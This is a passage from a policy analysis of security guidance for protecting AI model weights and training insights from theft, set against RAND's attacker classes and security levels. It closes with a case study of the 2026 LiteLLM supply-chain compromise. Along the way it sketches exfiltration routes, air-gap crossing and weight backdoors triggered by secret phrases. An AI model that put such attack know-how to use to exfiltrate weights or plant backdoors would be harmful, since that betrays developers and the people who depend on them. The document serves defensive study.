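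ETSI covers the confidentiality of weights in one sentence, which says that developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights or training data could be confidential. This requirement applies to the AI company, not to the bank whose servers hold the copy at risk, although the bank does have a general duty to secure its assets. ETSI is more specific about imitation. A developer that offers outsiders an interface to its model must apply controls against attacks through that interface, such as a limit on how fast a customer can send questions.

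### Separating the servers from everything else

UK NCSC and CISA call for "appropriate segregation" of environments that hold sensitive code or data, in both research and deployment. ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, kept separate by technical controls. This is firmer than the Profile, which lists separating the environments where programs run only as a consideration. But ETSI does not require this separation for the servers that answer users.

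For the servers that run the model, the NSA recommends using hardened containers or virtual machines, monitoring the network, and setting up firewalls with allow lists, which block every connection the company has not approved in advance. It also recommends zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder is already inside the network, so a request from another machine in the same rack needs the same proof of identity as one from outside.

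An allow list might let the bank's model server send data only to the customer chat program. An intruder could still send out the weights in pieces disguised as answers. If the assistant gives a million answers a day of two kilobytes each, it sends out two gigabytes a day. An intruder who replaced every answer would need 1,000 days to take two terabytes of weights, and customers would complain long before that. An AI company with a thousand times as much traffic sends out two terabytes a day, so the same theft could go unnoticed in its normal traffic. A limit on outgoing data would therefore protect the bank well, but would be less effective for the AI company. The NSA recommends watching for attempts to extract data from the model but does not suggest such a limit.

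### What administrators can reach

An administrator of the bank's servers could copy the weights or let someone else do it. The NSA recommends that administrators log in with a second proof of identity and work on privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administration, normally without email or web browsing. If an administrator opens a malicious attachment on an ordinary laptop, the intruder gets the laptop but not the workstation that controls the servers. The NSA also recommends that companies continuously check all devices with privileged access for signs of compromise and analyse staff behaviour for signs of an insider threat.

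The NSA guidance's strongest suggestion is two-person control over access to the weights, which the Profile mentions only as one of several possible measures. An intelligence service that bribed one administrator would then have to recruit a second. The NSA offers this as an example of how to close a blind spot and applies it to the system that controls access to the weights. The bank would also need to apply it to the management plane, because otherwise a single administrator could install altered firmware on a server and read the weights from there, bypassing the access system.

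The other documents give little detail on this subject. The UK NCSC and CISA guidance recommends access controls and least privilege in general terms. ETSI requires organisations to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" for securing models and pipelines. Read literally, this does not oblige them to implement the measures. Neither document mentions two-person control or separate workstations for administrators.

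### Updates and the way back

The UK NCSC and CISA want every product to include automatic updates by default. They also warn that changing the data, the model or the prompts can alter how the system behaves, so providers should treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them in advance. ETSI requires developers to supply security updates where possible and operators to pass them on. Operators must also tell users before updating a model. ETSI only recommends fresh security testing after a major update, which is odd given how much a new model can differ from the old one.

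Automatic updates close known holes quickly, but they were also how the SolarWinds backdoor reached its victims. The NSA advises organisations to inspect a new model in a secure development zone before running it in their normal environment, and to run a full evaluation before replacing one version with another. These checks would catch a faulty update and probably some malicious code, but they would not reliably catch a backdoor in the weights that responds only to a secret phrase.

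The NSA recommends preparing for automated rollback, a quick return to the last version known to be good. Rollback requires old versions, so the NSA advises archiving a hash and an encrypted copy of each release in a tamper-proof location and storing the keys elsewhere. The Profile gives archiving a low priority, so a company that uses both documents would do well to follow the NSA on this point. However, every archived release is another copy of the weights to protect. ETSI's principle on the end of a model's life helps with this by requiring developers and operators to delete the relevant data securely when they retire a model.

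### When something goes wrong

The UK NCSC and CISA tell organisations to assume that incidents are inevitable and plan for them. Plans should cover different scenarios, responders should be trained in AI incidents, and critical files should be backed up offline. Providers should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, so that customers can investigate attacks regardless of their budget. ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan.

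The NSA also advises that an organisation be able to block a suspicious user at once or, in a major incident, disconnect all inbound connections to the model. Disconnecting them would shut out an intruder who is sending commands from outside. It might not stop a program already on the server from sending weights out, so the organisation should be ready to cut outbound connections too. The NSA recommends storing logs where nobody can change them, because experienced intruders try to delete evidence of their activity.

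These measures are better suited to sabotage than to theft. A bank can replace an altered model with a clean copy, but a backup does not help once someone has copied the weights. The two sets of agency guidance and the ETSI standard give no specific steps for responding to theft, such as whom to warn or how to look for signs that the stolen model is being used elsewhere. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 do not cover theft either, because they deal with AI agents that take significant actions without instructions from either their operator or an attacker.

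### NIST's unfinished work

NIST has two projects under way that could make the guidance more precise. One is a set of overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls with supplementary guidance. The catalogue leaves many values blank. For example, one control limits failed logins but lets each organisation choose the number. An overlay could fill in such blanks for servers that hold model weights, so that two companies claiming to follow it would have to do the same thing.

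NIST proposed the project in August 2025, with five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers. The last matters most for companies that train large models. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests linking the catalogue's controls to the Profile's practices, which would add some of the detail the Profile lacks.

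Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which produces forecasts or scores. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The update was mainly a name change, after an executive order in September required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Starting with predictive AI may suit the many organisations that use it, but developers of the most valuable models must wait longer for guidance.

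The other project, the Cyber AI Profile, is separate from the Profile and has a different audience. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (December 2025), focuses on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. According to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the part on securing AI systems concerns organisations that integrate AI into their operations, such as power grids that use it to balance loads. This description fits the bank better than the company that built its model.

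NIST (2026) held a working session in April to discuss changes for the next draft. In August it still listed the document as a draft, next to the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* by Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026). The project is now called the Cyber SI Profile.

### Which attackers, and who checks

| Document | Stages covered | Binding force | Attacker named |
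|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines, November 2023 | Design, development, deployment, operation and maintenance | Voluntary | None |
| NSA deployment guidance, April 2024 | Deployment and operation | Voluntary | None, though especially meant for "high-threat" environments |
| British code of practice, January 2025 | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | Voluntary | None |
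| ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | The same five as the British code | Voluntary for companies; national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it | None |
| NIST control overlays | Use, fine-tuning and development, by type of AI system | None yet; NIST intends them as optional | No public draft yet |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Use of AI systems, AI for defence, defence against AI | Voluntary; still a draft | Attackers who use AI |

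None of the four finished documents names a state as the attacker or sets a measure for state attackers. UK NCSC and CISA note that the sophistication of an attack depends on the adversary, and tell organisations to consider their own "threat profile". The NSA repeats the point almost word for word. It also links many of its recommendations to minimum practices that CISA and NIST designed against the most common and damaging threats. Some of its other advice, such as two-person control and protection against emanations, would make spying harder, but the NSA doesn't estimate how much harder or say when a company needs these protections.

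ETSI lets system operators choose their controls according to cost and "corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable for a shop that uses AI to recommend shoes, but it works less well for a company protecting the weights of a leading model. Much of the harm from a theft by a foreign state would fall on people outside the company, and the company has little reason to count that harm when setting its risk tolerance.

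Leaving out state attackers is defensible here, as it is in the Profile, because most readers of these documents will never interest a foreign intelligence service. Governments do address the threat elsewhere. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo in June 2026 directed US agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The finished guidance for companies, however, has no separate tier for frontier models.

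Checks on compliance are also weak. No one audits companies against the 2023 guidelines or the NSA's advice, although the NSA recommends hiring outside experts to test a system before it goes live. ETSI has gone furthest by preparing a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing whether systems conform to its standard. But the deadline for national adoption of the standard applied to standards bodies, not to companies. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and its listing shows no linked directive or regulation.

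An assessor could easily confirm that the bank has an incident plan and has tested it. Judging whether the AI company's protections for its weights are "proportionate" would be much harder, because that depends on who might try to steal them.

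## RAND's scale of attackers and the security each one demands

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, estimates which kinds of theft each class could carry out, and lists the defences a company would need against each class. Later work builds on this scale, including the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the scale's top level.

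RAND considers only the theft of weights from frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND also thinks that weights are easier to guard than a company's other secrets, because the files are huge and few people need to read them in full. Data poisoning and other sabotage are outside the scope, so a company could meet RAND's highest security level and still train its model on poisoned data.

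### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. They describe operations rather than the groups behind them, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
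| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with experience in hacking, human spying, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
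| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state powers, plus access built up over decades |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company whose model would merely be useful to a foreign state should therefore expect OC4 attacks. It has to worry about OC5 attacks only if the state ranks the model among its top few targets, which is plausible for the leading developers.

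RAND groups criminal gangs and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A company that has kept gangs out for years may still have little protection against its own staff.

The budgets probably understate what states can do. A state that has already found a flaw in a popular phone can reuse it at little extra cost, so the price of one operation is a poor measure of the state's capability. The scale also counts human experts, so an attacker that hands part of the work to AI agents may achieve more than its headcount suggests.

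### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories mostly involve hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and keys, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system altogether. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers. The remaining four are reaching isolated data or networks, getting physical access, attacking suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. The attacks range from guessing a password to a military seizure of the data centre.

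To estimate which attackers could carry out which attacks, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats. The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, saw the provisional results, suggested changes, and debated them in workshops. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. A single operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them.

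In percentages, the estimates for three of the vectors are as follows.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside code built into the company's own software | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

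The attack through outside code is a supply-chain attack on software development. Most of the code in a typical company's programs comes from elsewhere, much of it from open-source projects with a few volunteer maintainers. An attacker slips malicious code into one of these projects and waits for the target's engineers to install the next version. In 2018 someone did this to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package, to steal Bitcoin and the keys to people's wallets. Nobody noticed for almost two months, and in that time people downloaded the malicious code eight million times.

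Extra copies of a model are a problem because a security team usually concentrates on the main one. Backups, a researcher's temporary copy and old checkpoints may be on machines that nobody watches. A company that saves a checkpoint every six hours for three months makes 360 checkpoints and has to protect or delete each one. One of RAND's examples from outside AI is a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped a USB stick in the street in 2017. The stick held unencrypted details of security patrols and the measures for protecting the Queen.

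Air gaps are among the strongest protections the Profile mentions, but states have long been crossing them. The usual method is to infect a USB stick that an employee will later carry inside. The security firm ESET found 17 families of malware that had used USB devices this way over 15 years, and suspected states in every case. An attacker can also break an important service, hoping that staff will hurriedly connect a debugging device to a machine that should have no connections. Air gaps can also be breached by accident. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks that test for leaks had about 300 unintended connections a year.

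OC5 attackers have a better than 80% chance of succeeding with 20 of the 38 vectors, and OC4 attackers with nine. RAND's text lists eight vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but not for states, although its table of scores contains nine. Better coding would do almost nothing against seven of those nine, because they exploit people, buildings or hardware: placing a spy as a job candidate, putting pressure on the organisation, defeating locks and cameras, opening protected hardware, reading signals that equipment gives off, armed burglary and military seizure.

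### How far to trust the scores

These numbers are expert judgements, not measurements of how often such attacks succeed. RAND describes them as a rough centre of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that matter most here. Their opinions on stealing weights by analysing a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously impossible.

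The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only basic security. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack, so an operation against it is probably less likely to succeed than the table suggests. But each score is for a single operation, and the chance that somebody succeeds goes up with every attempt.

RAND thinks the scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Experts can only judge attacks they know about, and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones.

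The scores are good enough to show that an old checkpoint is easier to steal than a file behind an air gap, but multiplying them together would not give a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular company will lose its model.

### Five levels of defence

RAND sets a security level, SL1 to SL5, for each class of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3, for instance, can "likely thwart" OC3 operations. RAND is more cautious about the highest level, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

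RAND drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum concrete measures a company would need. Roughly, a defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. The experts then adjusted the lists, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also does everything in SL1 to SL3. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a standard nor a compliance scheme.

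SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as a second proof of identity at login and updates within a few weeks. At SL2, a company keeps the weights on servers only, encrypts them with well-protected keys, and hires outsiders to test its defences. It also follows the Secure Software Development Framework. RAND therefore treats the framework as part of the defence against a capable hacker working alone for a few weeks. The Profile did not exist yet, but RAND would probably have placed it at SL2 too, because it has the same structure and allows the same freedom of choice.

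At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. At least two people approve every change to sensitive code, and nobody can get around this rule by editing the files directly. Programs that touch the weights are small and use as little outside code as possible. Suppliers whose staff or software could reach sensitive material need security as good as the company's own. The company regularly compares its security software with a protected reference copy. A similar comparison on SolarWinds's build server might have exposed the malware there. An elite outside team tests the system by attacking it with access to its design, its code and an employee's login.

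SL4 is much more disruptive for programmers. A change to the code that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve it overnight. Only programs that have passed a thorough review may run on devices with access to the weights. RAND thinks the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail such a review because they depend on so many other packages. The company would have to work hard to secure them, or write its own. All its software must also meet Level 3 of SLSA, an industry scheme for recording how a program was built. RAND warns that SLSA doesn't catch malicious code a supplier adds deliberately, and that the company has to check every underlying package separately.

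At SL5, the company writes all its software itself or gets it from an extremely reliable source, such as one the national security community recommends. Engineers prove mathematically that the most important hardware components work as intended. A dedicated team searches for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about. If the system breaks down and the only quick fix is to connect an outside device, the system stays down.

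RAND also calls for independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. A company needs two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises because a defence that works against an attacker with two zero-days may be useless against one with fifty.

### Limits on what can leave

Under RAND's SL3 benchmarks, nobody can read the weights directly. One option is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that limits the total data leaving it to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

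For a two-terabyte model, that would be 20 gigabytes a year. A thief doesn't need all two terabytes, because a model still works fairly well if each weight is compressed from 16 bits to four. The compressed copy is 500 gigabytes and would take 25 years to steal at that rate.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with about 50 accounts. The two suggestions conflict, because 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A single corrupt researcher would need more than 40 years to steal the compressed copy, but an intruder who controlled every account would need only ten months. A company that uses quotas would also need to enforce the lower total.

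At SL4, the limit applies to every connection and is built into the hardware, for example with cables that can carry only so much data. RAND's tentative figure is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 100 gigabytes in this case. The bank's chat assistant produces two gigabytes of answers a day, so it would use that up in 50 days. The bank could run more copies of the model, each with its own allowance, but every copy is another target. Rate limits caused what RAND calls a heated debate, in which some experts thought them incredibly useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would not work and would badly harm legitimate use.

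The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued mostly over details. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others found unnecessary or unworkable. Nearly everyone agreed on confidential computing, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips.

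### The Profile beside the benchmarks

The table shows how the Profile covers some of RAND's main measures. "Recommended" means the Profile says companies should take the measure. "Mentioned" means the measure appears only as an example or possibility.

| RAND's measure | First level | In the Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | SL1 | Recommended (PO.5.1, PS.1.1, PS.1.3) |
| Ongoing monitoring for unusual activity | SL3 | Recommended (PO.5.3), but the company sets the threshold |
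| Access to weights only through an interface that hinders copying | SL3 | Recommended in outline (PS.1.1 permits only indirect access) |
| Encryption of stored weights | SL1, stronger at SL2 | Mentioned (PS.1.3) |
| Approval by two or more people | SL3 | Mentioned (PS.1.3) |
| Isolated network | SL3 as an option, stricter at SL5 | Mentioned (PS.1.3) |
| Red-teaming by an elite outside team | SL3 | Red-teaming mentioned as a way to test models (PW.8.1) |
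| SLSA build records | SL4 | Mentioned, with no level (PS.3.2) |
| Insider-threat programme with background checks | SL3 | Absent |
| Cap on total data leaving the weights' environment | SL3 for some access, SL4 for all | Absent, though PO.5.1 recommends limits on users' activity |
| 24-hour wait for changes to weight-access code | SL4 | Absent |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Absent |
| Protection against emanations | SL4, stronger at SL5 | Absent |
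| Software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | SL5 | Absent, though PW.4.4 recommends checking acquired components |
| Independent layers of security | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 | Absent |

The Profile recommends none of the measures here that begin at SL4 or SL5. Its coverage of the SL3 measures is mixed. Its approach to weight access is sound in principle, but a company could satisfy it with an interface that returns one weight at a time. RAND specifically warns against this design because a user could query it repeatedly to extract the whole model.

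The two documents conflict on outside software. The Profile's suggestion to consider reusing an existing model is sensible for a small firm, since an established model has probably had more testing than anything the firm could build. But a company at SL5 would have to refuse almost every outside component.

The Profile reasonably omits guards and radio shielding, which don't belong in a document about software development. But the omissions of the 24-hour wait, the cap on outgoing data and the independent layers are gaps within its scope, because these measures concern how a company changes its code and sets up its development environments. The Profile does cover some things that RAND leaves out, including the checks for poisoned data in PW.3 and plans for withdrawing a bad model, so it would be more helpful to a company worried about sabotage.

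### Whether a missing benchmark makes the Profile inadequate

The Profile has no benchmark for stopping a state-level attacker. That makes it inadequate only if a document of this kind ought to have one.

RAND partly supports the premise. It observes that general security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own needs. Without a common way to calibrate, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. RAND accepts this where a company mainly risks its own money, but sees a problem where a failure would harm society at large. The theft of a frontier model would clearly cause that wider harm.

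This argument is about flexible frameworks in general, and RAND's example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. RAND did not criticise the Profile by name, and the final version did not come out until two months later. OpenPolicy did criticise the draft by name, but for its slow, manual methods and narrow scope. Applying RAND's argument to the Profile is a reasonable inference, but RAND did not make it.

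A defender of the Profile can reply that a risk-based baseline already gives a developer facing states everything it needs. If its threat study identifies foreign intelligence services as a threat, the developer can choose measures to match, up to the entire SL5 benchmark. A ten-person firm that fine-tunes a model for landlords doesn't have to justify leaving out measures such as armed guards. RAND's structure fits this defence quite well, because it uses the general framework as one of the foundations at SL2 and adds stronger measures to it.

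But this permission is not much help. The Profile doesn't specify which measures would be enough to stop a state, and a developer that would rather save money can choose weak ones. An outsider who hears that a company follows the Profile therefore learns almost nothing about whether it could keep out an intelligence service.

RAND's benchmarks only partly solve this. They aren't binding either, though they do indicate what security might be enough. At the top of the scale, however, the experts disagreed so much that NIST could hardly have turned their answers into firm requirements in July 2024. This weakens the case for a mandatory state-level benchmark in the Profile.

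NIST could more reasonably have made a smaller request, that each developer write down which class of attacker it means to stop and why it believes its measures would do so. A small firm could answer in one line, with "OC2". A frontier developer's answer would replace a vague claim about risk with one that a customer or a government could challenge. The Profile is adequate as a general baseline but inadequate as evidence that a company's weights are safe from a state, and Booth and colleagues never offered it as such evidence.

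### Secrets that fit into a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to other secrets worth stealing from a frontier developer, namely the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. One example would be a way to train the same model with half the computing power.

These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to getting nearly three times as much out of the same chips each year. A rival who stole a few years of these improvements could save years of work and train new models as well as run a stolen one.

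Insights are much harder to protect than weights, mainly because they are small. Limiting outgoing data to 20 gigabytes a year would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model for decades, but the idea behind a new training method might fit on one page, which a spy could photograph or memorise. Insights are also spread across code, documents, chat messages, experiment logs and the memories of everyone who worked on them. A company can confine its weights to a few servers, but its researchers take what they know home, to conferences and sometimes to jobs with competitors.

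Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories and match five "insight security levels" to the same five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted rated human spying and other risks from people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. In the 2024 scores for weights, by contrast, bribery had at most a 20% chance of success for OC1 and OC2. The likely reason for the difference is that researchers can reveal insights by talking too freely in social settings, without being bribed.

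The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know the whole of anything important. It gets stricter from the second level upwards. The third level adds formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes and separate parts of the network. At the top two levels, a company might need shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Researchers make progress partly by sharing half-finished ideas, so these rules would disrupt their work more than the equivalent rules for weights would. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't say which insights deserve such treatment.

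A company needs suitable protection for its weights before it adds protection for its insights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. But the two levels don't have to match. A company that thinks attackers mostly want the weights might reasonably protect them at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

The Profile covers insights less thoroughly than weights. Task PS.1.1 restricts access to source code, which covers only the parts of an insight that are written in code. No task in the Profile limits what employees may discuss or how many of them know how the next model works.

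### Where the leading companies stand

Public estimates of how well AI companies protect their models are rough and rely on interviews and published policies. In May 2024, RAND named eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies and reported that the companies had not yet fully implemented them. The priorities included keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, running insider-threat programmes, and having several layers of defence. RAND thought most were achievable within about a year.

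RAND did not assign a level to any company. But most of the eight priorities are SL3 measures, so the leading companies as a group had apparently not reached SL3 at the time. RAND relied on its research and interviews, including those with the 14 senior staff at such companies. These staff know their systems well but have reasons to be tactful about them, and RAND did not inspect anything itself.

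RAND concluded that no company in 2024 could protect an internet-connected model against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It said the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install, and doubted that companies would do this without outside pressure.

In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a newer but vaguer estimate, writing that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The estimate concerns insights, and they equate only the first two levels with basic good practice. They based their work on expert consultations, a literature review and a gap analysis, so this estimate is also an informed impression.

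Companies' promises to meet a security level can be mistaken for evidence that they have met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites a company that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. The company explains in a footnote that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures in the benchmarks. An auditor could check whether the weights are only on servers or whether two people approve each change, but would find it much harder to check whether a company is generally aligned with a goal.

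## Recorded attacks and experiments on AI development

RAND's scores are estimates of what attackers could do. A few attacks on companies that build AI are well documented, and researchers have tested other attacks in experiments, so some of the recommended practices can be checked against real events.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software use more than a hundred language models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

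LiteLLM's automated build system checked for vulnerabilities with Trivy, an open-source scanner that a group called TeamPCP had already compromised. The maintainers wrote in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) that they believed the attack had started there. The altered scanner exposed a token, a kind of password for programs, that allowed its holder to publish new versions of LiteLLM. The attackers used it to upload their packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the build system. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that the source code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The SolarWinds intruders had exploited the same gap between source code and finished program six years earlier.

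The malware searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys, login keys for other machines, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a cluster. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to Trend Micro, it also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor for running more code later. On a training cluster, the malware could have given the attackers a foothold in the management plane.

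PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the two hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked them. LiteLLM's maintainers say the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer window is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and the usual rate for all versions combined is about 1,700. A user first reported the malware after 79 minutes. A bug helped expose the malware, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

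Nobody knows how many organisations had anything stolen. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) identifies more than 2,500 organisations that may have been exposed, but warns that exposure does not confirm compromise. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's wider campaign potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*.

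One confirmed victim, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, which has not confirmed this (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began investigating whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. If any stolen files describe how these companies train their models, a rival could learn some of their methods without breaking into the companies themselves.

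TeamPCP does not seem to have had a state's resources. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes it as a criminal group that steals data and extorts its victims. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, describes a loose community of skilled people from several gangs, who once ran a contest with a $1,000 prize to find recruits. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that in August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were leading members. The group probably belongs in OC3 on RAND's scale. RAND's experts had given OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of success with malicious outside code, so they expected this kind of attack from such a group.

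### Which practices would have stopped it

| Practice | Who recommends it | Effect on the March attack |
|---|---|---|
| Install only exact versions listed in a lock file, with their hashes | PyPI | Stops it, unless someone updated the list that day |
| Refuse packages less than three or seven days old | PyPI (three days, as an example), FBI (seven, as an example) | Stops it |
| Compare the download with the registry's hash | The Profile asks for integrity checks (PW.4.4) | None, because the registry computed the hash from the malicious file |
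| Publish only from an approved build system, with short-lived tokens | PyPI | Makes the stolen token useless |
| Give build accounts as little access as possible | The Profile (PO.5.1), FBI | Does not stop the malware, but limits what the stolen keys can open |
| Watch build machines for unexpected outgoing connections | FBI | Could reveal the theft, probably after it has begun |

The first measure has the best evidence. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to download the newest version. The official LiteLLM Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, specified exact versions instead, and its users escaped the attack.

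The Profile asks companies to verify the provenance of acquired components as well as their integrity. Provenance was the right thing to check, since these files had not come from LiteLLM's normal build system. But the project only adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's scheme for linking a release to an approved build system, after the attack. A company that followed the Profile carefully in March might therefore still have installed the malware. The Profile's advice on components does not include a waiting period, which takes little effort and would have worked.

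A waiting period works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, and the malicious code in event-stream went unnoticed for almost two months. An intelligence service could write malware that does nothing for the first month, or that runs only on one chosen company's machines. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to exempt them.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen access tokens for GitHub's command-line tool to submit malicious packages and approve them. Trusted Publishers removes the risk of a stolen publishing token but gives little protection against someone who controls the accounts that approve releases, so *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* overstated its effect in saying that it removes the attack route entirely.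 The attackers also reached the Docker images, which had been the safe option in March.

RAND's SL3 rule that two people must approve a change would not necessarily have helped, because an attacker with two stolen accounts can act as both. The 24-hour delay at SL4 might have helped, since it gives the real owners a day to notice. RAND requires the delay only for code that controls access to weights, but it would make sense for releases of popular packages too.

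In May 2026 a worm that the FBI attributes to TeamPCP also put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the package for using the French company Mistral's models, according to LiteLLM's later *Security Update* (2026). The same month TeamPCP said it had compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories, after a GitHub developer installed an infected extension. The Profile has no AI-specific advice for task PO.5.2, which covers securing developers' computers.

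### The Google engineer

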